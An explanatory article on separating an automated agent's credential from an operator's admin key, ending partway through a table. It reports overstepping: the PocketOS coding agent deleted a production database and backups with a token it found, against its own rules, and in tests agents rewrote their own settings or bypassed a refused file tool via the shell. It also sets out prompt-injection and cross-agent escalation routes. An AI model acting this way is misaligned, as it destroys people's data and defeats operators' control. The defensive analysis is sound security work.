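# Two-key administration: separate credentials for an operator and an automated agent

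## What the two keys do and what separating them should prevent

Two-key administration lets an automated agent work inside a computer system without letting it run that system. The agent, a program that acts towards a goal with little supervision, holds a credential that is good only for routine work. The operator, the person or team responsible for the system, holds a separate credential, and only that one can change permissions, control the audit log or repair damage. The alternative is a single credential for both jobs. At Railway, a hosting provider, one token could delete everything when its customer PocketOS lost a database in 2026.

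A credential is a secret or signing key that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy, including a thief. The agent's credential is called the agent key, and the operator's is called the admin key.

An online shop might use an agent to answer support tickets. All day the agent reads tickets, looks up orders, writes replies and pays refunds of up to $50. Somebody also has to set the $50 limit, decide which orders the agent can see, keep a record of what it did and manage the backups.

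| Group | Operations in the support system | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Read a ticket, look up an order, send a reply, refund up to $50 | Agent key |
| Configuration | Raise the refund limit, widen the agent's scope, issue or revoke a credential | Admin key |
| Audit | Switch off logging, delete log entries, shorten the time the system keeps them | Admin key |
| Recovery | Restore or delete a backup, erase tickets for good, replace a lost key | Admin key |

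Every operation below the first row of the table is administrative because it changes permissions, credentials, audit settings or recovery material (the backups, spare keys and records that the operator needs to restore the system after damage). Some operations are harder to classify. The agent's work has to be logged, but if the ticket server writes the log entries, the agent needs no permission on the log. Deleting a ticket is routine if the server keeps deleted tickets for a month somewhere the agent key cannot reach, but it should require the admin key if deletion is immediate and final.

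Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and two of them apply to this split. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. They write that its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error, and that it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, which they credit R. Needham with observing makes a lock more robust. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

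Despite its name, two-key administration is mostly an application of least privilege. The safe-deposit box and the weapon are cases of two-person control, where one act needs both keys. In the support system, each key works alone within its own scope, and no operation needs both. Saltzer and Schroeder say that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat a true two-key lock. Two-key administration gives that protection against the agent's mistakes but not against the operator's, because a thief with the admin key needs nothing else. An operator who worries about that can add two-person control by putting the admin key under a quorum, a minimum number of key holders who must act together. Two-key administration does share the two-key lock's physical separation, with different people or programs responsible for each key. If both keys sit in one file on the agent's machine,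 they aren't actually separated.

### Three threats and five routes

The support agent reads text from strangers all day, and one of them may write a ticket telling it to export the customer list. Prompt injection is text like this, which an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026), model developers had not fully solved prompt injection as of May 2026, so a designer has to assume that it will sometimes succeed.

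An attacker can steal the agent key without manipulating the agent. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports that attackers in August 2025 stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot product of the company Salesloft, and within ten days reached more than 700 organizations without stealing any passwords. The agent's instructions and training do not restrain a thief. But a thief with only the key cannot use the agent's machine, including its files and local network, while someone who manipulates the agent can use both the key and the machine.

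The remaining threat is that the agent oversteps its authority without any attacker involved. It might hit a permission error halfway through a refund and look for a way around it, or misread its task and tidy up things nobody asked it to touch.

The separation of keys should hold in all three cases, because it does not depend on why a request arrives, only on whether the agent key can lead to an administrative operation. Privilege escalation is the gaining of permissions that nobody granted. For the support agent there are four ways to escalate, and a fifth route that does its damage directly:

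1. Edit the policy. The agent's permissions are written down somewhere, in a file, a database table or a settings page. If the agent can write there, its scope is whatever it chooses.
2. Issue a new credential. A new key with a wider scope is an obvious problem. A new key with the same scope is a quieter one, since it goes on working after the operator revokes the original.
3. Find an admin key within reach. It may be in a configuration file, or in a ticket where an engineer once pasted it.
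4. Induce a more privileged program to act.
5. Alter the log or the backups. This may bring the agent no new permission, but it destroys the evidence or the means of repair.

The fourth route uses a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority which that person lacks. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

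Hardy argues that the compiler acted with both its own authority and its user's, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes only to that file, so there is no file name to abuse.

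The support system could easily contain the same fault. An export tool might run with the admin key and save its report wherever the request specifies. If the agent requests a report and gives the location of the policy file, the tool overwrites the agent's policy, which the agent has no permission to change. If the agent also controls the text of the report, it may be able to write the new policy. The agent can also be the deputy. A customer has no right to see other people's orders, but the agent does, and an instruction in the customer's ticket may get the agent to look them up. Two keys do not prevent this, but they limit what the customer can obtain to what the agent key permits.

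Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes substitute for preventing one. They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the owner will see the damage. They doubted that this works in computers, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the internal record of it. A log that the agent can edit is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did.

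### The property, and a test for it

Checking the agent's list of permissions is not enough to show that these routes are closed. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a file X. To answer, you have to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

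The same regress gives a precise statement for two keys. Let P₀ be the agent's permissions at the start, including whatever it can read or run on its own machine. For any set of permissions P, let G(P) be everything that a holder of P can obtain by using P, through any of the first four routes and without the operator's help. Then compute

P₁ = P₀ ∪ G(P₀), P₂ = P₁ ∪ G(P₁), and so on.

If a system has a fixed, finite list of permissions, applying G repeatedly must eventually add nothing new. P* is the resulting set, and A is the set of administrative operations. The design holds if P* and A share no members. The fifth route needs no separate treatment because A already includes altering the log or the backups. G has to be applied to the whole set rather than to one permission at a time, because permission to write a script and permission to schedule one may each be harmless alone, but together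 they let the agent run its own code under the administrator's account.

Here is a version with four permissions:

- T: read and answer tickets
- F: read the shared folder of reply templates
- C: change permissions
- B: delete backups

C and B are administrative, and whoever has C can grant themselves any of the others. The agent starts with T and F. If the folder contains only templates, neither T nor F leads to anything else, so P* is {T, F} and the design works.

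Now suppose an engineer has left a deployment file in the folder, and the file contains an admin key that carries C. In the first round F yields C, and in the second C yields B. The third round adds nothing, so P* is {T, F, C, B}. The design has failed, but a reviewer who compared only the agent's official permissions would see no difference between the two versions.

The test result is only as good as the tester's knowledge of which access leads to other access, and it holds only for the day of the test. Tallam describes how ordinary changes, such as a new team membership or an updated agent configuration, gradually make actual access differ from intended access, even without an attacker.

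A well-known theorem addresses whether a test like this can always give an answer. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) model a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the table in steps of six kinds: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, create or destroy an object. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not have it, and a starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Before testing for safety, they remove the "reliable" subjects, who could grant the right but whom the owner trusts not to. The two-key test leaves out the operator for the same reason. It must still include the export tool,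 which is not meant to do harm but carries out the agent's instructions.

They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of permissions. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, rights represent the tape's symbols and the machine's state, and commands carry out its moves. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for all machines. The construction needs commands that create new subjects because the tape must be able to grow without limit.

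Restricted systems are more tractable:

- If every command performs only a single step, safety is decidable. Harrison and colleagues bound the shortest run of commands leading up to a leak at g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1, for g rights, s subjects and o objects, so a program can in principle try them all. They concede that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the original proof of how hard this case is, and corrected it.
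- If no command can create anything, safety is again decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the table.
- Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, presented a specific system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of proving that a particular system is safe, and the ticket example is much easier than the hard cases. Its list of permissions is fixed and its rules only add to the agent's permissions, so the calculation must finish in a few rounds. That guarantee weakens if an agent can create new roles or credentials, unless something limits the permissions they can carry.

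### Harm within routine permissions

A design can pass the test and still let the agent do a lot of damage. An agent could pay out $500,000 in ten thousand $50 refunds without performing an administrative operation. Trading keys on the exchange Hyperliquid cannot withdraw money, but an agent holding one can still lose money through permitted trades.

Information leaks work the same way. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a column by an executive at the identity company JumpCloud, describes researchers who manipulated GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on code repositories. They got an agent to fetch information from private repositories and publish it in public comments. The agent had permission to do both, so it did not escalate its privileges.

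The remedies are a narrower scope, limits on amount and rate, and human approval for selected acts. In the column's example, an invoice agent may read documents and update certain fields but needs approval to change a supplier's bank details. Each approval takes someone's time, however, and an operator who has to approve fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

### Current guidance from OWASP and NIST

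OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) ranks goal hijacking through hidden prompts first and identity and privilege abuse third. Its example of the latter is leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. OWASP's recommended measures, as the identity vendor Descope quotes them, include a separate identity for each agent, short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens for each task, and human approval for actions that change the agent's goal. The identity and token measures limit what the agent key can do. The approval measure is closer to an admin key, although it concerns goals rather than permissions.

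NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions. They ask how an organization can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how to make logs tamper-proof, and which controls limit the harm after a successful prompt injection. These questions cover much of two-key administration, but none is about a separate administrator credential, and the paper sets no requirements.

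The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by one of the paper's authors. In a later post based on those comments, NIST wrote that many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. NIST invites further comments, with no fixed deadline, on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI". NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology.

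## PocketOS and Railway, 2026: one token that could delete everything

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one those companies relied on, along with the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, gives that date, though some outlets give a later one. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database.

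According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a disk that Railway attaches to a running program, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent escalated its privileges by using this stronger credential to send a single web request, `volumeDelete`, and Railway's server deleted the volume in nine seconds.

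Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. It also recited a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything. But Crane says the rule is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his own project settings, so the agent probably had the instruction and deleted the volume anyway.

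Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored its latest usable backup, which was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild newer bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway took two days to recover the lost data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the apparently complete recovery.

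### Crane's account and Railway's

Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the single request and the token on the user's machine, but describes the token and the backups differently.

| Subject | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Every token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had account scope |
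| Deletion | The API asked for no confirmation | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups |
| Recovery | Railway had no yes-or-no answer after 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

Crane wrote that Railway did not scope tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway did limit some tokens to one environment or one workspace. By August 2025, its *Public API Reference* also separated team tokens from personal ones and told users not to share their personal tokens. But Crane was right that Railway did not limit which operations a token could perform, so Crane could not have created a token that could only change domains.

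The backup dispute is harder to settle because Abdelwahab does not say outright which copy Railway restored from, although the off-site backups are the obvious candidate. Crane could not rely on those backups on the Saturday, because he could not see them and Railway had not promised to restore from them. Another customer had already made the same API call by mistake on 13 April, deleting the wrong one of two volumes. That customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether Railway held any infrastructure-level copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and offered no recovery in that thread.

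The same reply also weakens Abdelwahab's claim that the agent skipped Railway's safeguards by going to a "legacy endpoint". The employee quoted Railway's API documentation, which already warned that this call permanently deletes the volume and its data, so the agent had used a public operation in the documented way.

### Four kinds of API access

Railway's hierarchy explains why one token mattered so much. An account belongs to one or more workspaces, a workspace holds projects, and each project has environments such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* lists four kinds of access:

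| Access | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One whole workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deploying a service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approves | Other companies' apps |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an app limited access through a browser, without pasting a key into the app. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an app can request viewer, member or admin access to a workspace, and the user picks which workspaces to share. The app never gets more access than the user's own role allows. The app's tokens expire after an hour, according to Railway's sign-in guide for agents.

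The other three are long-lived secrets that users create on a settings page. Selecting "No workspace" there creates an account token, so the option that sounds most limited gives the broadest access. Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. The company knew that people struggled with this. When it announced its OAuth login in January, it described users creating a token by hand and hoping they "didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026).

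Some users reached the account token by trial and error. In the Railway forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao, who had not realized that workspace and account tokens differed, learned that a workspace token would not work for the resources in question but an account token would. A user who gets an error from a narrow token and success from a broad one has little reason to look for something in between.

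### Five remedies, tested one at a time

If the only Railway credential on the machine had been a project token for staging, the server should have refused to delete the production volume, because Railway says such a token works only for requests to its own environment. However, the agent's request named the volume itself, and a volume can have an instance in each environment, according to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*. That document does not explain what happens if a request made with a staging token names a volume that production also uses.

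The bigger difficulty is that the agent used a token made for managing domains, not a staging token, and a company's customer-facing domains normally point to production. A project token for production might have handled that job, but it would probably have permitted the deletion too. Limiting the agent's own token to staging helps only if nobody leaves a production token where the agent can find it.

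If deleting volumes had required a separate admin key, the agent's request with the domain token would have failed in every environment. Railway offered no token that lacked the power to delete volumes, but an operator could have approximated one with a second account. Railway (2025) had introduced Admin, Member and Deployer roles for people in a workspace, and an account token can do only what its owner can do. A token from an account with a more limited role would therefore have been weaker, though how much weaker depends on what that role can delete.

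Crane wants destructive operations to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and he suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. However, an agent can type the name. A code sent to Crane's phone would work as an admin key, provided the agent could not read the phone's messages. Requiring confirmation would also interrupt automation. For example, a script that deletes test volumes every night would stop until somebody approved each deletion or gave the script its own admin key, which someone would have to store safely.

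**An admin key kept off the machine.** Splitting the token's permissions between two tokens would not have helped if Crane had saved both on the same disk. Suppose the agent starts with permission to work in staging (S) and to read files on the developer's machine (R). D stands for domain changes and X for volume deletion.

- With the single token, R leads to a file that gives both D and X. The agent ends up with {S, R, D, X}.
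- With two tokens on the disk, R leads to one file that gives D and another that gives X. The agent again ends up with {S, R, D, X}.
- With the admin key somewhere else, R leads only to D. The agent ends up with {S, R, D} and cannot delete the volume.

An agent that searched unrelated files for one token could keep searching after a refusal, so the admin key has to be somewhere the agent's account cannot read, such as another computer or a device that requires a person's touch. The operator must also avoid signing in as an administrator on the agent's machine, because `railway login` saves a session there, and that session is also a credential.

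**Backups out of the agent's reach** would not have stopped the deletion, but with them PocketOS could have restored recent data on Friday evening. Railway's ordinary volume backups do not qualify. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of them, and Railway's API also has a command for deleting individual backups. Railway's Postgres guide recommends logical dumps (exports of the database's contents) as protection against losing the volume, but a broad token may still reach a dump stored in the same project.

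Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident with this layout, in which primary and recovery data sat in "one reachable failure domain". Jarmak also notes that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose compromise would destroy it. For an operator, this means that no credential an agent holds or can find should be able to delete backups or shorten their retention period. If an agent could cut retention from 30 days to one, the backup system would delete the older backups automatically. The agent may still create backups, and it is fairly safe to allow restores that leave the old copy in place.

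Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published a week after the incident, announced that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. With this delay, the agent could still have taken PocketOS offline using the same token, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone the deletion. A delay needs no second key and keeps existing scripts working, so it is much easier to impose on every customer than a new permission system.

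A delay does need somebody to notice in time. For a deletion on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours run out on Sunday afternoon. It also fails if the agent's token can cancel the waiting period, or if the damage takes a form that the delay does not cover. Two later forum threads show such gaps:

- muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had replaced a volume in May. The answer was that Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the user had wiped it instead.
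- pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, found a database's tables empty in September while the volume itself was healthy. Railway's support bot said the company could not restore the data because the user had never enabled backups.

An agent with ordinary write access to a database can empty its tables without calling `volumeDelete`, so the delay cannot replace independent backups.

### Can a predefined set of tools stop an agent from going rogue?

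Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools. Because the server offers a fixed list of tools, he writes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

The tool list does restrict an agent that has no other access to Railway. Railway's documentation of the hosted MCP server lists no tool for deleting a volume, so an agent with only those tools could not have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. But the PocketOS agent had a terminal and a token, and it called the API directly instead of going through the MCP server.

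Much the same route remains open. By default, Railway's MCP connection reuses the login saved on the developer's machine, and the command-line tool's `railway api` command uses that login to run operations from the public API. Railway also instructs coding agents to fall back on a script that calls the API when neither MCP nor the command line offers what they need. An agent that can run terminal commands can therefore bypass the MCP connection's list of tools. Connecting through OAuth is safer because it needs no saved command-line login, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects to share.

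The tools on the list also deserve some suspicion. One of them, `railway-agent`, passes a plain-language request to Railway's own AI agent, which has "access to the same primitives you do", according to Railway's *Changelog #0287* (2026). Abdelwahab says this agent stages destructive changes, meaning it prepares them for a person to review before they take effect. This review step can work. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported a lost database in May, but Railway replied that the user's screenshots showed staged changes that had never gone through.

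But the MCP server also offers `accept-deploy`, which applies staged changes. An agent could ask `railway-agent` to prepare a deletion and then call `accept-deploy` itself. Railway marks `accept-deploy` as destructive and says that clients which respect the marking will ask the user for confirmation. If the user's editor is set to approve everything automatically, no person reviews the deletion. Railway also ships a local version of the server that does include `remove_volume`. This tool shows a preview and then requires `confirm: true`, which the agent sends itself.

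Railway's documentation is more cautious than Abdelwahab's post. It advises users to review destructive requests and to keep the server away from production where possible. The server rejects project tokens, the narrowest type of API token, because it needs a user's identity for billing and audit records.

### Token scopes since May 2026

Abdelwahab promised to look again at how Railway presents its tokens. The explanations have improved. Railway's guide for agents now tells them to choose the narrowest token that does the job, and Railway's *Access groups* tells administrators to treat a workspace token as equivalent to workspace admin access. But Railway has not changed the tokens as Crane asked. It still documents the same four kinds of access, with no API token limited to a single kind of operation. The headlines of its weekly changelog from May to mid-July mention point-in-time recovery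 for Postgres but no new token scopes.

In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. It did not mention OAuth's viewer access, which Railway designed for apps that sign users in. The answer suggested the MCP server and custom instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, and PocketOS already had similar instructions.

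## Coding agents that can write their own permission files

The PocketOS agent needed a stray token to exceed its authority, but a coding agent on a developer's own computer may need only permission to edit files, because the rules that limit it are also stored in a file.

Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and GitHub Copilot all combine a language model with a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests. Before running a command, the harness checks whether its settings allow the command, require the developer's approval or forbid it. Claude Code keeps a developer's personal rules for a project in `settings.local.json`, a text file in the project's folder. According to UpGuard (2026), a security company that studied thousands of these files, Claude Code offers to add a rule when the developer keeps approving similar commands.

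Operating systems normally protect files by user account. The developer owns the settings file and the agent runs under the developer's account, so the agent has the same access to the file as the developer. The developer's login therefore serves as both the agent key and the admin key.

The test from the ticket example also applies here. Let W be permission to write files in the developer's account, C permission to change the agent's own rules, and X permission to run any command without asking. The agent starts with {W}. The rules are in a file it can write, so the first round adds C. The second round adds X, because the agent can now change the rules to allow any command. It ends up with {W, C, X}. The harness can prevent this by blocking changes to its own settings, but the block has to cover every way the agent can write a file, including shell commands and scripts.

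### The GitHub Copilot flaw of 2025

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a prompt injection could get GitHub Copilot to make an ordinary edit to its own settings file and switch off the approvals that later actions would have needed (Willison, 2025, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*). The attacker did not need to steal a credential or break the approval mechanism.

Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. The attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, but a user must do something, such as open the attacker's material. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12. A day after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

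Willison wrote that by September 2025, sensible agents could no longer change their own settings. Rehberger then found a way around that restriction on machines with more than one agent. Copilot might be unable to edit its own settings but still able to edit Claude Code's like any other file. A manipulated agent could loosen the rules of a second agent, which could then do the same for the first. Rehberger called this cross-agent privilege escalation and considered it practical with the tools and defaults of the time.

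An operator therefore has to apply the test to the whole machine, because two agents can each pass when checked alone and fail when installed together. A harness that protects a fixed list of files also needs an update whenever somebody installs another agent with its own settings file. A file permission that covers every program the agent's account runs doesn't have this problem.

### Tests on three agents in October 2026

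Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how well such refusals hold. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as file permissions and audit logs, and used documentation, source code and earlier research to judge whether coding agents have equivalents. They counted a protection as enforced only if the agent cannot bypass it, the agent cannot tamper with it, and somebody can verify that it works. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions meets none of these conditions.

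They then ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the prediction for 16 mechanisms, led to a more precise description of seven, and changed the verdict on two. These two were process identity and the labels that show which agent sent a message. The researchers had expected to find neither, but the agents had both in an unreliable form. They chose mechanisms whose behavior the documentation could not settle, so 16 out of 25 does not estimate how accurate the other 91 verdicts are.

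Each run took place in a fresh, isolated container with no internet access. The researchers ran all three agents without their interactive interfaces and connected them to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They tested three permission modes: default, edits (which allows file edits) and bypass (which skips approvals). In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In the others, the model chose the tool calls, usually with five runs per setup.

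| Test | Claude Code 2.1.289 | Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Gemini CLI 0.62.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes in which the agent changed its own settings file | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass and edits |
| Rewrote its own transcript in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No, a shell-syntax filter blocked the attempt |
| Loaded a forged transcript record on resuming | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
| Model printed another process's secret when asked | 4 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

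The settings result covers both project-level and user-level files. Li and colleagues note that they showed the files were writable, but not that the programs adopted the changes. In the notation above, they confirmed only that W reaches the file.

An agent gains little by changing its settings file during a bypass session, because it can already act without approval. The change matters more if the developer later starts a stricter session and the harness loads a rule the agent wrote. Gemini CLI's result in edits mode is more worrying. A developer who chooses that mode agrees to let the agent edit files, but is probably thinking of source code and may not realize that the agent can also edit the file that controls its commands.

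The tests also showed that blocking a write in one tool is not enough. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in bypass mode. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. In bypass mode, a shell command got past the path check in all three products. The model was trying to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent had been, and no attacker was involved.

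**Inherited credentials.** Programs often receive API keys through environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Every tool process, helper agent and tool server that the coding agent starts inherits the agent's variables. In scripted runs under all three harnesses, a process could also read the variables of another process run by the same user. If a developer starts a deployment program with an admin key in its environment, an agent running under the same account can therefore read the key without finding it in a file. This is the third escalation route, finding an admin key within reach.

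When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the value in nine of 15 runs. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the value every time, but the harness still let it read the secret. Delegating a job to a helper agent did not reduce access. In all 45 runs, the helper could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

**Transcripts.** The transcript is the agent's record of a session, and the agent reads it when the developer resumes that session. Systems such as HashiCorp Vault keep audit logs outside the agent so that it cannot falsify them. A transcript that the agent can edit can also be used to insert instructions. All three products loaded a correctly formatted forged record as a user message. To forge a record, an attacker needs write access to the user's files. The resumed session did not inherit the old permission mode, which limits what a forged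 instruction can do if the developer resumes in a stricter mode.

These results show whether a boundary held in a particular version, not how often an attack would succeed. The researchers use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials. When all n runs succeed, its lower limit at 95% confidence is n/(n + 1.96²). For five runs that is 5/8.84, or about 0.57, so the true rate could be well below 100%. Scripted runs are more conclusive because they test fixed code.

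Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence on attack rates, from tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions. In the corresponding mode of OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers had tuned their prompts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so prompts tuned against the current models might succeed more often. The scenarios involved harms such as data theft and fraud through a browser, so the results are weak evidence about agents that edit their own permission settings.

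### Putting the rules out of the agent's reach

Claude Code treats some locations, such as the `.git` and `.claude` folders, as protected paths. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code automatically approves writes to protected paths only in bypass mode, or in planning sessions where bypass mode is available. This agrees with the tests, in which Claude Code changed its settings only in bypass mode.

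A project's settings files also cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode. This protects a developer who downloads a stranger's project, and it prevents an agent from editing those files to start the next session in either mode. The user-level settings file, which applies to all of a developer's projects, can still select bypass mode, so it needs more protection.

Deny rules go further because they block a tool or command in every mode, including bypass. But the agent may be able to get the same effect another way. Li and colleagues give the example of using Python to delete a file when a rule blocks the usual delete command, `rm`. If the agent can edit the file that contains a deny rule, it may also be able to remove the rule.

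Managed settings address this weakness. An administrator puts rules in a system-wide file that overrides the developer's own values, and can use it to set the starting mode for a whole organization or to remove auto mode. Permission to write this file is the nearest thing Claude Code has to an admin key. Li and colleagues list read-only configuration as missing from coding agents, but managed settings come close to providing it if the agent's account cannot write to the file. Li and colleagues did not cover this file in their experiment on settings.

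That condition failed on Windows in early 2026. *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that Claude Code looked for its managed settings in a folder that did not exist by default. Windows let ordinary users create that folder, and Claude Code did not check who owned it or who could write to it. An ordinary user could therefore create the administrator's settings, and Claude Code would load them for everyone who started it on that machine. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.75.

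The database describes an attack by one user on another, which requires a shared computer and a victim who starts Claude Code after the attacker has planted the file. GitHub rated it 5.4 out of 10, or medium, on version 4 of the standard severity scale. The advisory copy in OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) also lists 7.3, or high, on version 3. On an affected machine, an agent running under an ordinary account could also have created the folder and, in effect, written the admin policy. An operator who relies on managed settings should check who can write to the file and the folders above it, and what happens when the file is absent, since this flaw depended on the folder not existing.

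An operating-system sandbox restricts a running process rather than a single tool. Codex CLI uses one in its default and edits modes, and it stopped writes outside the project folder in the October tests. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands on macOS, Linux and WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A sandbox can close the shell loophole if the settings file is outside the area where the agent may write. But Claude Code can retry a command outside its sandbox, so the operator has to control that exception too.

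For unattended work in bypass mode, Anthropic requires a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. On Linux and macOS it also requires a user other than root, the administrator account. An agent in a container may still be able to rewrite its own rules, but the new rules can't let it do anything the container blocks. It can still use any folders and credentials that the operator brings inside. If PocketOS had copied its Railway token into a container with network access, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

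Giving the agent its own user account restores the two keys on one machine. The developer owns the settings file and lets the agent's account read it but not change it. The operating system then applies this limit to the file tool, the shell and any script the agent writes. The separate account also stops the agent from reading the environment variables of the developer's other programs, since that access in the tests depended on both processes running as the same user. Anthropic notes that on Windows and Linux, Claude Code protects its own stored credentials with file permissions, which block other accounts but not programs running under the same one.

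The separate account must not have administrator rights or permission to run commands as the developer. It makes everyday work less convenient, because files that the agent creates belong to another user and both accounts need access to the project. The developer may have to install tools twice and set up a separate login for each service, but can then give the agent's logins narrower access. Some operators instead move permission checks to a server on another machine, where the agent cannot reach them through its local file access.

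### Broad rules and tired reviewers

These protections are less convenient than letting the agent work uninterrupted. UpGuard collected 18,470 `settings.local.json` files from public GitHub repositories and counted the commands that developers let Claude Code run without asking.

| Command allowed | Share of files | What the command can do |
|---|---|---|
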